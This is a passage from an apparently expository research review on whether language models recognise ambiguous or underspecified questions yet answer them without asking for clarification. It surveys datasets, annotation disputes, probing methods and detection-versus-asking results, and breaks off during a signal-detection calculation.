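# Whether language models recognize ambiguous requests that they answer without asking

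## Ambiguous requests and the ways an assistant can respond

An ambiguous request has more than one plausible reading, and the readings call for different answers. For example, "Who played Annie?" could refer to the 1982, 1999 or 2014 screen version of the musical, each with a different actress in the role. *Knowing but Not Showing* (Su and Cardie, 2026) uses this as its example of a question about a work that exists in several versions.

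An underspecified request differs slightly from an ambiguous one. Its meaning is clear, but it leaves out a fact that the answer depends on. *On Overcoming Miscalibrated Conversational Priors in LLM-based Chatbots* (Herlihy, Neville and colleagues, 2024) gives the example "Is my outfit appropriate for the event I'm attending tonight?", which nobody could answer without knowing the outfit and the event. The paper also reports that a classifier marked more than 23% of 600 English queries from OpenAssistant, a public collection of chatbot conversations, as missing information without which a good answer is difficult. Researchers often study the two kinds of request together, and many call both "underspecified".

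### Five kinds of reply

A language model assistant, such as ChatGPT or Claude, can do five things with the question about Annie.

| Reply | What the assistant writes | What it costs the user |
|---|---|---|
| Silent answer | The name of the 2014 actress, and nothing else | A wrong answer that looks complete, if the user had another version in mind |
| Answer with a stated assumption | The same name, with a note that it takes the question to be about the 2014 film | A correction, if the assumption is wrong |
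| List of readings | All three versions, with the actress in each | Some extra reading |
| Clarifying question | "Which version do you mean?" | One more exchange before any answer |
| Refusal | A statement that it cannot answer | The answer |

The best response depends heavily on the request. For Annie, a list is probably best, since three names fit on one line. For the outfit, a list would have to cover every plausible dress code, so a short question would give the user much less to read. Herlihy and colleagues describe this as a trade-off between a reply's usefulness and the effort of reading it, and they use length as a rough measure of that effort. They also distinguish clarifying (asking at most three questions) from interrogating (asking more than three), which they think no sensible user would tolerate.

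Real replies combine different kinds of response. *MTRAG-UN* (2026), a benchmark of conversations in which the assistant draws on retrieved documents, prescribes a reply based on how many readings a request has. With two or three, the assistant should describe each and ask which the user means. For example, its reply to a vague question about an astronaut has a sentence each on Ellen Ochoa and Kalpana Chawla, followed by a question. With four to eight readings, it should list them without descriptions and ask. When the number of readings has no practical limit, it should just ask.

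Mixed replies are hard to count because studies classify them differently. *It Depends* (2025), a study of unclear references, labels a reply "clarification" only if it asks for information without offering any interpretations, so the astronaut reply would not count. Su and Cardie count any reply that contains a clarifying question. Other researchers group questions with refusals and statements that information is missing, and call them all abstention, so their abstention rates don't show how often a model asks.

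A model's default behavior is what it does with a request when no instruction mentions ambiguity or clarification. Usually it answers, even though the same model will often call the request ambiguous if someone asks. Kuhn, Gal and Farquhar (2022), in *CLAM*, had already noticed this in models of the GPT-3 family. Su and Cardie measured it in ten models of the GPT-4.1 and Claude 3.5 generation and earlier. Nine of the ten called more than half of a set of ambiguous questions ambiguous, but none asked a clarifying question about more than 5% of them. The gap is the difference between how often a model recognizes ambiguity and how often it acts on it by asking. A popular explanation, which Su and Cardie share, is that models know a request is ambiguous but answer without asking because training rewards answers. Both the claim about training and the claim about what models know need closer examination.

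### What a model sees and earns in training

Training begins with pretraining, in which a network learns to predict the next token (a word or a piece of one) in a large body of text. The Allen Institute for AI publishes the data and code for each training stage of its Olmo 3 models, which were pretrained on up to 5.9 trillion tokens (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, *Olmo 3*, 2025). People wrote most text of this kind, and people ask each other clarifying questions. *ClarQ* (2020) gathers about 2 million such questions in 173 subject areas from Stack Exchange, a network of question-and-answer sites. A classifier picked them out of some 6 million candidates, so the count is an estimate, and we can infer little from it about their share of all pretraining text. Kuhn and colleagues guessed that dialogues with clarifying questions are scarce in training data, but they did not count them.

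The next stage is supervised fine-tuning, in which the model learns to imitate example replies to requests. Later developers built on the recipe OpenAI used for InstructGPT, a forerunner of ChatGPT. *Training language models to follow instructions with human feedback* (Ouyang, Wu and colleagues, 2022) describes about 13,000 training prompts at this stage. Hired contractors wrote the replies and marked 5.1% of the prompts as ambiguous. The model learns to ask or to guess depending on which the contractors did in their replies to those prompts. For the version of Olmo 3 that reasons before it answers, the examples include synthetic ones with long written reasoning.

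Preference training then pushes the model toward responses that people, or a model of their choices, rank higher. OpenAI's contractors ranked between four and nine outputs for each prompt. A second network, the reward model, learned to predict the rankings, and the assistant learned to produce what the reward model scored well. Which reply to "Who played Annie?" would win such a contest? The written guidance leaves room for several. In the instructions for the final evaluations, Ouyang and colleagues count as helpful "answering the question they meant to ask, even if they mis-asked it", and they also count asking for clarification when an instruction is too confusing. (Those instructions governed the evaluations. For the training labels, OpenAI had its contractors put helpfulness to the user first.)

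*Modeling Future Conversation Turns to Teach LLMs to Ask Clarifying Questions* (Zhang, Knox and Choi, 2024) points out that raters normally give single-turn labels, ranking candidates for the next reply based only on the conversation so far. They therefore compare a clarifying question with a complete answer without seeing what the question leads to. The paper proposes two-turn labels, for which the rater answers the clarifying question and reads the assistant's next reply before judging which first response was better. If a direct answer and a question do equally well, the direct answer is preferred, so that the model does not learn to ask unnecessary questions.

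Recent training recipes discourage long replies. *Rufus-Air* (2026) uses a reward model to score open-ended replies, which no program can check, and lowers the score of good replies that run too long. Olmo 3's developers adjusted the preference data for their chat model to favor concise replies, though they also included conversations of several turns. Favoring brevity discourages listing many interpretations of a request, but it does not obviously discourage asking a short clarifying question.

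The last stage is reinforcement learning on tasks with checkable answers. The model attempts a mathematics problem or a piece of code, a program grades the result, and training makes successful attempts more likely. This stage produces reasoning models, which write out a long chain of reasoning before they answer. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a practical guide to these methods, notes that developers often skip preference training when the goal is reasoning or agent work. If the grader only compares the final reply with a reference answer, a clarifying question earns nothing and a lucky guess earns full marks. A task that includes a user who can answer could reward asking. Even then, as the same guide stresses, reinforcement learning cannot strengthen an attempt that the model never makes, so it could not teach a model that never asks to start asking.

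### Three senses of recognizing ambiguity

To say that a model "recognizes" an ambiguous request can mean three things, and researchers measure each in its own way.

The simplest response is the stated judgment, which a model gives when someone asks it directly whether a request is ambiguous. Su and Cardie prompt the model to act as an expert, list four signs of an ambiguous question (such as having several interpretations), and ask for a verdict, an explanation and the possible readings. This prompt helps the model a lot because it introduces the idea of ambiguity before the model has processed the question, whereas a model that receives only "Who played Annie?" has no such cue.

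Recognition can also mean a signal inside the network. A language model processes text in layers, and at each layer it computes a list of numbers, often several thousand, for every token. That list is the token's hidden state. Zhang, Duan and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Neurons Carry Strong Signals of Question Ambiguity in LLMs*, average the hidden states over all the tokens of a question at one layer and train a probe on the result. A probe is a simple classifier. Theirs multiplies each number in the averaged list *h* by a weight, adds everything up and squeezes the total into a probability:

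p(ambiguous) = σ(w · h + b)

Here *w* holds the weights, *b* is a constant and σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. If the probe sorts new questions correctly, the hidden states contain something correlated with ambiguity before the model starts writing. This doesn't show whether the model uses it. Researchers test that by steering, which means adding a chosen vector to the hidden states while the model runs and seeing whether its replies change.

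A model can also point out the problem unprompted. This is easiest to see in reasoning models because they write so much down. *Answering the Unanswerable Is to Err Knowingly* (Liu, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gave such models mathematics problems with missing information, including an expression that uses an undefined operation ⊗. In one transcript, the model writes that the problem may lack sufficient information, considers whether the operation is associative, and keeps returning to the same questions. This remark was not entirely unprompted, since the prompt had permitted "I don't know" as a reply. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (Wen, Dong and colleagues, 2026) gave no hint. It removed details from research questions, passed them to agents that search the web and write long reports, and looked for any sign in the reasoning or the report that the agents had recognized the omission.

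One reason a model may answer an ambiguous question without asking for clarification is that it knows only one answer. *What Is a Clarification?* (Tang, Tomov and colleagues, 2026) uses the example "Who voiced the snake in the Jungle Book?" The answer is Sterling Holloway for the 1967 film and Scarlett Johansson for the 2016 one. The paper calls the full set of correct answers the question's world ambiguity, and the part of that set that a given model knows and can produce its model ambiguity. A model that knows only the 2016 film has no second answer to choose from. If asked whether the question is ambiguous, it might still say yes, because famous stories get filmed more than once. That judgment would be correct even though the model didn't know the other answer, so it would be odd to accuse the model of hiding what it knows.

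Detecting a flaw in a question and responding to it can also be separate steps inside a model. Du and Hu (2026), in *Recognition–Refusal Misalignment in LLMs*, studied questions that have no answer, such as the cotangent of −540°. In models from 1.7 to 70 billion parameters, they found a direction in the hidden states that separates impossible questions from answerable ones. This direction is almost at right angles to the one that governs refusals of harmful requests, so the refusal mechanism is ill-suited to detecting it. Steering along the first direction did, however, make the models more or less likely to treat a question as invalid. The finding may not carry over to ambiguous questions.

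Finally, an agent's silence about a gap in a request is weak evidence that it missed the gap. Wen and colleagues label a run "Unaware" when neither the reasoning nor the report shows any sign that the agent noticed the gap, and this was the most common label for all three agents they tested. But a probe might still find a signal of the ambiguity in such a run, and the same agent might answer correctly if asked whether the request was ambiguous.

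### Judge models, simulated users and AUROC

Experiments on ambiguity produce thousands of free-form replies, too many to sort by hand, so researchers use a second language model, called a judge, to label them according to written instructions. Su and Cardie's judge answers four yes-or-no questions about each reply: whether it refuses, asks a clarifying question, answers, or only answers. A reply can both answer and ask. The scheme has no label for a stated assumption or a list of readings, so the first three rows of the table above are all labelled "only answered". Wen and colleagues use the labels Ask, Assume and Unaware, and they count a reply as recognizing the ambiguity if, for example, it says it takes the question to be about the 2014 film. They compared their judge's labels with human ones on 192 replies and got a Cohen's kappa of 0.92, where 0 is the agreement expected by chance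 and 1 is perfect agreement.

A clarifying question is useful only if someone answers it. In most experiments, a simulated user does, usually a language model that has been given the hidden intent. Kuhn and colleagues give the assistant an ambiguous question, such as "When did he land on the moon?", and give the simulated user the full version, "On what date did Alan Bean land on the moon?", so that it can supply the missing name. Zhang, Knox and Choi give the simulated user the intended answer, tell it to stay silent if the clarifying question misses the point, and discard any reply that reveals the answer. Simulated users are cheap and repeatable, but a real person who wanted a quick fact may close the window instead of answering.

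Ambiguity detectors, whether probes or prompts, often produce a score instead of a yes-or-no answer. Kuhn and colleagues, for example, use the probability that a model assigns to the word "True" after the phrase "This question is ambiguous:". Researchers usually summarize such scores with the AUROC, the chance that a random ambiguous item scores higher than a random clear one. Suppose two ambiguous questions score 0.9 and 0.4, and two clear ones score 0.6 and 0.1. The ambiguous question scores higher in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect detector gives 1.

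Evaluating a yes-or-no judgment takes two figures: the hit rate, which is the share of ambiguous requests that the model calls ambiguous, and the false alarm rate, which is the share of clear requests that it calls ambiguous. A model that calls every request ambiguous has a perfect hit rate but is useless, because its false alarm rate is also 100%. A model can't raise its AUROC this way, because the AUROC depends only on the order of the scores. For the same reason, the AUROC doesn't show how high a score must be before the model calls a request ambiguous. If the ambiguous questions score 0.04 and 0.03 and the clear ones 0.02 and 0.01, the AUROC is a perfect 1, but a model that calls a question ambiguous only when the score is above 0.5 would miss both ambiguous questions.

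## What makes a request ambiguous, and who decides

To measure how often a model recognizes ambiguous requests, someone must first decide which requests are ambiguous. The main datasets differ greatly in how this was decided, and some of the requests labeled ambiguous actually have a different kind of problem.

### Four reasons a question may lack a good answer

"What is the capital of Georgia?" is ambiguous. The answer is Tbilisi if the user means the country and Atlanta if the user means the US state. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (Lee, Park and colleagues, 2026) uses this question as its standard case.

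"Janet had some eggs and ate one. How many eggs does she have now?" is underspecified. It can only mean one thing, but nobody can answer it without knowing how many eggs Janet had at the start. Li, Kim and Wang (2025), in *QuestBench*, use this example to separate the two problems. In their account, answering takes two steps: turning the words into variables, equations and a target, and then solving for the target. An ambiguous request causes trouble at the first step, because the words fit several sets of equations. An underspecified request causes trouble at the second. Janet's problem translates in only one way:

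y = x₀ − x₁, with x₁ = 1

Here x₀ is the number of eggs at the start, x₁ the number she ate and y the number left. A problem is underspecified if its equations and known values do not determine y. This one is underspecified because x₀ could be anything.

A question is unanswerable if nothing the user could add would help. *Benchmarking Hallucination in Large Language Models based on Unanswerable Math Word Problem* (Sun, Yin and colleagues, 2024) includes a problem about how many triangles with no height and no width would fit inside a two-inch square. Sometimes the only problem is that the model doesn't know the answer. "What is Uma Thurman's middle name?" is clear and has one answer, Karuna, but a given model may never have learned it. The user presumably doesn't know either, so asking them wouldn't help, but a web search would settle it. A clarifying question is therefore no use in either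 case, though it can help with the Georgia and egg examples.

Some questions are hard to classify as ambiguous or not. Zhang and colleagues list "Who is the current prime minister of Iraq?" among their ambiguous questions. The word "current" fixes the time, so for the user the question has one reading and one answer. But the answer changes over time, and a model whose training data ended last year can't tell whether it has changed since. When Zhang and colleagues steered a small model called Gemma 7B, it replied that it had no access to real-time information. That is a sensible reply from a model that lacks recent news, but it doesn't show that the model found two readings.

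Other questions are ambiguous in principle, even though most people who ask them mean the same thing. *AmbigQA* (Min, Michael et al., 2020) opens with a question about when the first Harry Potter film came out. The film premiered at a London cinema on November 4, 2001, and went on general release on November 16, so either date could be the answer. Presumably almost all the people who type this question into a search engine want the second date, though nobody seems to have surveyed them.

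### Labels on real questions

Min and colleagues built the dataset that Su and Cardie, Zhang and colleagues, and Tang and colleagues all use. They took 14,042 questions that people had typed into Google and paid crowdworkers to search English Wikipedia for every plausible answer. When a worker found several answers, they also rewrote the question for each one, changing as little as possible, so that only that answer fitted. Two workers did this for every question in the development and test sets, and a third checked their results unless the two agreed exactly. More than half of the questions in those sets had several answers.

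People often can't tell that a request is ambiguous until they look things up. "How many sacks does clay matthews have in his career?" seems clear to anyone who doesn't know that two American football players, father and son, share the name. A model may parse the English correctly and still miss the ambiguity because it lacks information about the father.

AmbigQA labels a question ambiguous if a diligent searcher found more than one answer on Wikipedia, and unambiguous otherwise. The ambiguous share is 47% in the training set, where a single worker handled each question and nobody checked the work, and 51% in the development set. Min and colleagues think the lone workers missed some answers.

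Researchers also need clear questions for comparison, and they can get them from AmbigQA in two ways. Zhang and colleagues pair each ambiguous question with one of its rewrites. For example, adding "NBA" makes "Who won MVP at the All-Star game 2018?" clear. But rewrites tend to be longer than the originals, since the usual edit adds a year, a name or a condition, and a detector could do well just by detecting the extra detail. Su and Cardie also tested models on 425 questions for which annotators had found only one answer. Those are natural questions, but some may have a second reading that the annotators missed, and a model that correctly flags one as ambiguous is scored as raising a false alarm.

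Lee and colleagues rechecked the labels of 1,679 AmbigQA questions by hand, after setting aside questions whose answers change over time. They use a stricter definition, under which a question is ambiguous only if it has valid answers that cannot all be true under a single reading. "Where is the Colosseum?" is unambiguous by this definition, because Rome, Italy and Europe are all correct answers. They moved 206 questions from ambiguous to unambiguous, about a third of those originally labeled ambiguous, and only 15 in the other direction. If they are right, ambiguity that the original annotators missed explains few of the models' false alarms on AmbigQA, but many of the models' apparent misses could be correct judgments.

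Much of this is a dispute about definitions, though. Min and colleagues found that 16% of a sample of 100 AmbigQA questions were ambiguous about the type of answer. For example, someone who asks who sings a song could mean the band or its lead singer. Lee and colleagues count the band and the singer as two aspects of one answer, so they consider such a question clear. They also count "How should I organize my desk?" as clear, because the many possible tips don't conflict. They say that question would fall into two of the eight categories of ambiguity in the CLAMBER benchmark.

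Tang and colleagues found more obvious errors in AmbigQA, where some rewrites change the question instead of interpreting it. For "Who landed the first quad jump in figure skating?", one rewrite is about the first woman to do so, which is not a plausible reading of the original. Another item counts as ambiguous only because it combines two questions, when and where the Winter Olympics began. The paper therefore includes AmbigQA-HQ, a corrected set of 100 questions, 96 from AmbigQA and four new.

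In *SituatedQA*, Zhang and Choi (2021) collected questions whose answers depend on when or where someone asks them. For time, they took questions unchanged from existing datasets, such as "How many seasons are there for American Horror Story?" For place, they had to make their own, so they used a program to delete place names from search questions, leaving questions like "When was the last time states were created?" The answer is 1996 in Nigeria and 1959 in the United States.

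Zhang and Choi treated place-dependent and time-dependent questions differently because earlier annotators had. Those annotators often threw out place-dependent questions as ambiguous, but readily gave the current answer to time-dependent ones. Zhang and Choi likewise expect a system that receives no date to give the most up-to-date answer. Their label for time therefore means that the answer changes, and doesn't imply that anyone would wonder what the user meant. Zhang and colleagues lose this distinction in their work on probes, where they treat the version without a time or place as ambiguous and the version with one as clear. The added context can also be very easy to spot, since Zhang and Choi append a stock phrase such as "as of 2017" or "in Tokyo" when they supply it themselves.

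Only one of the main datasets, ClariQ, has a label that is directly about asking. Its annotators scored how much each request needs clarification, from 1 to 4 (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2020, *ConvAI3*). The requests come from about 300 web search topics, which experts turned into conversational sentences. *Building and Evaluating Open-Domain Dialogue Corpora with Clarifying Questions* (Aliannejadi, Kiseleva and colleagues, 2021) gives examples. "What is average charitable donation?" scores 1, and "I'm looking for information on worm" scores 4. "What is von Willebrand Disease?" scores 3. Its meaning is clear but it is broad, and an annotator may have felt that a good answer depends on what the user wants to know about the disease. Kuhn and colleagues needed yes-or-no labels, so they counted scores of 3 and 4 as ambiguous, including the von Willebrand question.

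### Questions altered on purpose

Other researchers start with clear questions and make them ambiguous. Kuhn and colleagues did this to create Ambiguous TriviaQA, a set of 200 pairs of clear and ambiguous questions. In some questions they replaced a name with a pronoun, so that "Where in England was Dame Judi Dench born?" became "Where in England was she born?" In others they replaced a phrase with the class it belongs to, as when "the Atlantic" becomes "this ocean". Each ambiguous question lacks exactly one piece of information, so a simulated user can easily supply it.

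It also makes the damage easy to see. A model can notice that "she" refers to nobody without any knowledge of the world, whereas the Clay Matthews question requires knowing about two football players. Lee and colleagues call the first kind surface-detectable, and they looked for it in a log of 10.4 million web searches. Simple text patterns picked out about 124,000 candidates, and a manual check of 6,336 confirmed 1,511. These figures put such queries at roughly 0.3% of the log, even counting fragments like "what is the" and random typing, though Lee and colleagues describe them as prevalent. A high hit rate on Ambiguous TriviaQA is therefore weak evidence of how a model would do on the ambiguous questions people usually ask.

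Lee and colleagues made a larger set of the same type with GPT-4o, an OpenAI model. GPT-4o rewrote trivia questions to make them ambiguous and then judged its own rewrites, and those it did not call ambiguous were discarded. The set therefore can't be used to measure how often GPT-4o recognizes ambiguous questions, because the filter removed the ones it missed.

In mathematics it is possible to prove that a problem is missing information. For GSM-Q, one part of QuestBench, Li and colleagues started from grade-school word problems. Annotators solved each one, and the team discarded any that seemed ambiguous or that led them to a different answer from the official one. The annotators then wrote the remaining problems as equations and removed one value that the solution needs, so anyone can check from the equations that the problem is underspecified. But the model chooses from a list of possible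 questions (one option is that no question is necessary), which hints that a question may be needed. GSM-Q therefore tests whether a model can pick the right question, but not whether it would have thought of asking.

UMWP, Sun and colleagues' dataset, is less tidy. It has 5,200 word problems, half of them labelled unanswerable, but only 32% of that half simply lack a key fact. Another 49% contain what Sun and colleagues call ambiguous information. In one, Jack received "some" emails in the morning, five in the afternoon and eight in the evening, and the problem asks how many more he received later in the day than in the morning. The problem has the same kind of gap as the one about Janet's eggs, which Li and colleagues use as an example of underspecification *as opposed to* ambiguity. It isn't strictly unanswerable either, because Jack could look up the number. A further 4% ask about the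 wrong object, such as the profit on each apple when a man buys and sells oranges. Many people would assume a slip and work out the profit on each orange, which would have counted as helpful under OpenAI's guidance for judging InstructGPT because it answers the intended question.

*The Hallucination Tax of Reinforcement Finetuning* (Song, Shi and Zhao, 2025) describes a similar dataset called SUM, for which OpenAI's o3-mini altered competition problems in much the same five ways as UMWP. Two of the researchers checked a sample and found that 87% of the altered problems really were unanswerable, so about one in eight may still have a solution, although all 246 problems in the test set passed a human check. The target reply is "I don't know" in SUM and a statement such as "Information missing" in UMWP. Neither dataset is designed to test whether a model asks for the missing number.

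### How far people agree

| Dataset | What the annotators judged | Agreement |
|---|---|---|
| AmbigQA | All valid answers to a question | F1 of 60.8 |
| SituatedQA (time) | Whether the answer depends on when someone asks | Fleiss' kappa of 0.62 |
| SituatedQA (place) | Whether the answer depends on where someone asks | Fleiss' kappa of 0.56 |
| ClariQ | How much a request needs clarification | Cohen's kappa of 0.78 |
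| SUM | Whether an altered problem is unanswerable | Cohen's kappa of 0.52 |
| Lee and colleagues' labels | Which of four classes a question belongs to | Cohen's kappa of 0.81 |

These figures are not directly comparable. F1 measures the overlap between two workers' lists of answers, where 100 means identical lists, and Fleiss' kappa is a version of kappa for more than two annotators. Agreement is moderate for several of the datasets. It is higher for AmbigQA after the checking stage, when the researchers' own answers to 50 checked questions matched the workers' with an F1 of 89. The highest kappa comes from two annotators who had helped write the definition they were applying.

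People often reasonably disagree about whether a request is ambiguous. Zhang and Choi's annotators split over "when were electric trains introduced", which could be about the world or about the user's country. The researchers dropped the 11% of questions with split votes or mostly "maybe" votes, so the published labels make the annotators look more certain than they were. Other people may disagree even with unanimous labels. UMWP includes an altered problem only if three volunteers all called it unanswerable, yet five other volunteers who worked through a sample of 200 problems averaged an F1 of 93 against the labels. F1 combines the share of unanswerable problems they caught with the share of their "unanswerable" verdicts that matched the labels. It would be unfair to expect a model to match any of these datasets perfectly.

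### Ambiguous for whom?

All these labels treat ambiguity as a fact about the question. Tang and colleagues' distinction between world and model ambiguity makes it depend on who is answering too. For a question x, they define the set of correct answers across all its readings as

W(x) = { y : p\*(y | x) > 0 }

where p\*(y | x) is the true probability that y is the right answer, given only the question. World ambiguity is the number of answers in W(x). The answers that are available to a particular model form a smaller set,

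M(x) = { y in W(x) : p(y | x) > 0 }

where p(y | x) is the probability that the model gives y as its answer. (Strictly, a language model gives every possible text some tiny probability, so in practice only answers with a non-negligible probability count.) Model ambiguity is the number of answers in M(x). For the question about the snake in the Jungle Book, W(x) has two members, but M(x) has one if the model knows only the 2016 film.

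M(x) is not directly observable, so the paper estimates it with a method called CircleClar. The method asks the model six times to list every plausible answer and pools the lists. For each answer, the model then writes a clarified question that should have only that answer, such as one that specifies the 1967 film. Finally, the model answers each clarified question ten times, and the original answer stays in the set if it makes up at least 60% of the replies. If the model had also listed the actor who voiced the bear, for example, he would drop out because the model should not name him when answering a clarified question about the snake.

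To test CircleClar, Tang and colleagues needed a reference set of the answers each model could give reliably. They asked each model the human-written rewrites and included an answer if the model gave it at least nine times out of ten (eight for database queries). CircleClar came closest to these reference sets in seven of twelve combinations of model and dataset. Its advantage was largest for small models, and a rival method did better on the corrected AmbigQA questions with GPT-5.5, the strongest of the four models. The larger models reliably gave more of the correct answers, but even the strongest gave far fewer than the datasets list.

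The number of answers in the estimated set can also serve as an ambiguity score. CircleClar had the best AUROC overall at detecting questions for which the model has at least two answers available, while most existing detectors were close to chance. Those detectors do much better at detecting world ambiguity. So a detector that matches the AmbigQA labels may not help much in finding questions where a model has two answers available and gives only one, which are the clearest cases of a response leaving out information the model has.

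Lee and colleagues object to such definitions because they tie ambiguity to one model, so the labels could change with every update. That is a good reason not to build a public benchmark this way, but it matters less when the aim is to find out what information one model had when it answered. A bigger difficulty, which Tang and colleagues acknowledge, is that M(x) leaves out readings that a model recognizes but cannot answer. Under their rule, a model abstains if M(x) is empty, answers if it has one member and asks if it has more. A model that has information only about Johansson, but recognizes that there may be other Jungle Book films, would therefore answer "Scarlett Johansson". A user who had the 1967 film in mind would get a wrong answer without any warning. It would be better for the user if the model named the film its answer refers to, or searched for the others.

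### From a label to a question

Even a correct label does not determine what the assistant should have done, because it records that a question has several answers but not how likely each one is. The Harry Potter question therefore gets the same label as one whose readings are equally common. Min and colleagues asked for "equally plausible" answers, but the annotators could not check with the people who had typed the questions. ClariQ's scores come closer to measuring whether a clarifying question is worth asking, but its annotators also had to guess what a user would want. Whether to ask depends on how likely each answer is and how bad a wrong guess would be, and none of the labels includes either.

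Min and colleagues designed AmbigQA to reward systems for returning every answer, each with the rewritten question that leads to it, rather than for asking the user to clarify. They wanted to spare the user another round of conversation. Such a list is usually short, with about two answers per question on average. Yet Su and Cardie's judge would mark it as "only answered", and it would count as evidence that the model had failed to act on the ambiguity.

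## Models asked to judge questions and models asked to answer them

The claim that language models recognize ambiguous questions but don't ask about them goes back to 2022. In CLAM, Kuhn and colleagues showed two OpenAI models of the GPT-3 family labeled examples, then had them score new questions for ambiguity. For Ambiguous TriviaQA, the prompt contained five example questions, each marked "True" or "False" for ambiguity. The stronger model, text-davinci-002, reached a high AUROC on all four sets of questions.

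The same model almost never asked for clarification when it had an ordinary question-answering prompt. It still rarely asked after Kuhn and colleagues added a sentence saying that the assistant asks for clarification if a question is ambiguous or imprecise. Its accuracy on an even mix of ambiguous and clear questions rose only from 34.3% to 37.5%. Accuracy reached 54.8% when a program had the model classify each question first and, if the ambiguity score was high, write a clarifying question, which the program passed to a simulated user. Of 100 clarifying questions the model wrote, 84 were suitable. Kuhn and colleagues concluded that the best models of the time could detect ambiguous questions but didn't normally ask about them.

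That comparison favored detection, though. The model was given five labeled examples when it judged questions, but only a one-sentence instruction when it was supposed to ask. The examples also showed the same edits that made the test questions ambiguous. Kuhn and colleagues had chosen not to use AmbigQA, whose ambiguities are often harder to spot. They mention that other researchers fine-tuned GPT-3 on questions derived from it. Of the questions that the fine-tuned model treated as clear, 44.5% were ambiguous.

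### Poor detection on CLAMBER

*CLAMBER* (Zhang, Qin and colleagues, 2024) came to almost the opposite conclusion about detection. Its benchmark has about 12,000 queries in eight categories. Four cover requests that leave out who, when, where or what, such as a request for gift ideas for the user's mother. One covers words with several meanings, and another covers pronouns that could refer to more than one person. The last two cover prompts that contradict themselves and questions about invented entities.

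The GPT-3.5 version of ChatGPT did best of the five models, averaging 54% accuracy across four ways of prompting on a test where guessing would get about 50%. Asking it to analyze the question first, without giving it examples, raised its accuracy from 54% to 57%. The other models, versions of Llama 2 and Vicuna, tended to treat most queries as ambiguous.

Some of the labels are debatable. A question about the habitat of the "inyidiidae" is labeled ambiguous, although the problem is that the animal doesn't exist. In another item labeled ambiguous, Matthew bought Joshua a pizza after he asked for more food, and the question is who wanted the food. Most readers would probably say Joshua. Items like this one may partly explain why all five models scored close to 50% on the pronoun category.

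In two of the four prompting methods, Zhang, Qin and colleagues did not ask the model whether the query was ambiguous. They told it to answer or ask a clarifying question, beginning with "The answer is" or "The clarifying question is", and treated its choice of opening as its judgment. Under this prompt, without examples, Llama 2 70B was right on only 21% of queries in each of the four categories with missing details. Each of those test sets had 200 ambiguous queries and 800 clear ones, so a model that asked a clarifying question every time would score about the same. A model can evidently ask far too many clarifying questions when the prompt presents a question as one of two acceptable replies.

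In the two other methods, the model analyzed the query before it answered or asked, and the format made its reply depend on whether it had judged the query ambiguous. CLAMBER therefore can't show a gap between recognizing and asking. It shows that models of that generation were bad at telling ambiguous queries from clear ones when the clues were less obvious than an unclear pronoun.

### Ten models and two prompts

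Su and Cardie tested ten models on 1,000 questions drawn at random from AmbigQA, of which 575 were labeled ambiguous and 425 clear. They asked each model to answer each question and, in a separate prompt, to say whether the question was ambiguous. GPT-5-nano then checked the answers for clarifying questions and refusals. Su and Cardie ran both prompts with and without Wikipedia passages retrieved for each question.

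The table shows their results without passages. The d′ column, explained in the next part, measures how well a model tells ambiguous questions from clear ones and is calculated from the two columns before it.

| Model | Ambiguous questions called ambiguous (hit rate) | Clear questions called ambiguous (false alarm rate) | d′ | Ambiguous questions it asked about | Clear questions it asked about |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
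| GPT-4.1 | 75.5% | 51.8% | 0.65 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 54.8% | 30.4% | 0.63 | 2.3% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o | 80.3% | 61.9% | 0.55 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4 | 15.0% | 5.9% | 0.53 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 61.2% | 41.4% | 0.50 | 0.7% | 0.2% |
| GPT-4o mini | 60.3% | 49.2% | 0.28 | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | 68.7% | 61.6% | 0.19 | 4.9% | 5.4% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 68.0% | 63.3% | 0.13 | 0.3% | 0.0% |
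| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65.2% | 60.5% | 0.12 | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Qwen2.5 14B | 69.7% | 68.2% | 0.04 | 1.9% | 2.8% |

Eight of the ten models called roughly 60% to 80% of the ambiguous questions ambiguous. When asked to answer the same questions, seven models gave an answer more than 95% of the time, and the lowest rate was 86%. Refusals were very rare. Claude 3.5 Haiku asked for clarification most often, on about 28 of the 575 ambiguous questions, and GPT-4.1 did so on about two. Su and Cardie use the phrase "knowing but not showing" for this pattern, in which models judge a question ambiguous but answer it without asking for clarification.

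However, Haiku asked for clarification slightly more often on clear questions than on ambiguous ones, so it wasn't responding to ambiguity. The same is true of Qwen2.5 14B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet is the only model in the table that asked for clarification more than a handful of times and did so mostly on ambiguous questions (about 13 ambiguous and one clear).

The judge's labels are also inconsistent. According to the judge, GPT-4.1 answered 99.5% of the ambiguous questions, never refused, and asked for clarification 0.3% of the time. At least 99.2% of its replies should therefore be labeled "only answered", but the reported figure is 91.7%. The judge more likely misapplied that label than detected hedging in the missing replies, because a gap of about six points also appears for clear questions. This hardly affects the main finding because the rates of asking are so low.

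### How much the models knew

Most of the models also called many clear questions ambiguous. Six of the ten did so for more than half of the clear questions, so their high rates of flagging ambiguous questions are weak evidence that they recognize ambiguity.

Signal detection theory, which psychologists developed to study how people perceive faint signals, addresses this problem. It assumes that each question gives the judge some amount of evidence of ambiguity, and that the judge says "ambiguous" when the evidence exceeds a threshold. Sensitivity is how much the evidence tends to differ between ambiguous and clear questions, and the criterion is the threshold. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) applies the theory to models that must decide whether to act, and shows how a single accuracy figure can mislead. Gemma 2 9B and Phi-3.5-mini have nearly the same balanced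 accuracy, 0.65 and 0.64, on a test of when to use a tool. But Gemma rarely uses the tool even when it should, and Phi uses it on most examples, including many where it shouldn't.

The calculation for GPT-4.1 starts from Su and Cardie's appendix, which reports that the model correctly judged 75.5% of the ambiguous questions and 48.2% of the clear ones.

Hit rate: H = 0.755

False alarm rate: F = 1 − 0.482 = 0.518

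Balanced accuracy: (0.755 + 0.482) / 2 = 0.62

Balanced accuracy is the average of the accuracies on the two classes, so a model that always gives the same verdict scores 0.5. Sensitivity, written d′, uses the function z, which converts a proportion into a position on the bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. For example, z(0.5) is 0 and z(0.84) is about 1.

d′ = z(H) − z(F) = 0.690 − 0.045 = 0.645

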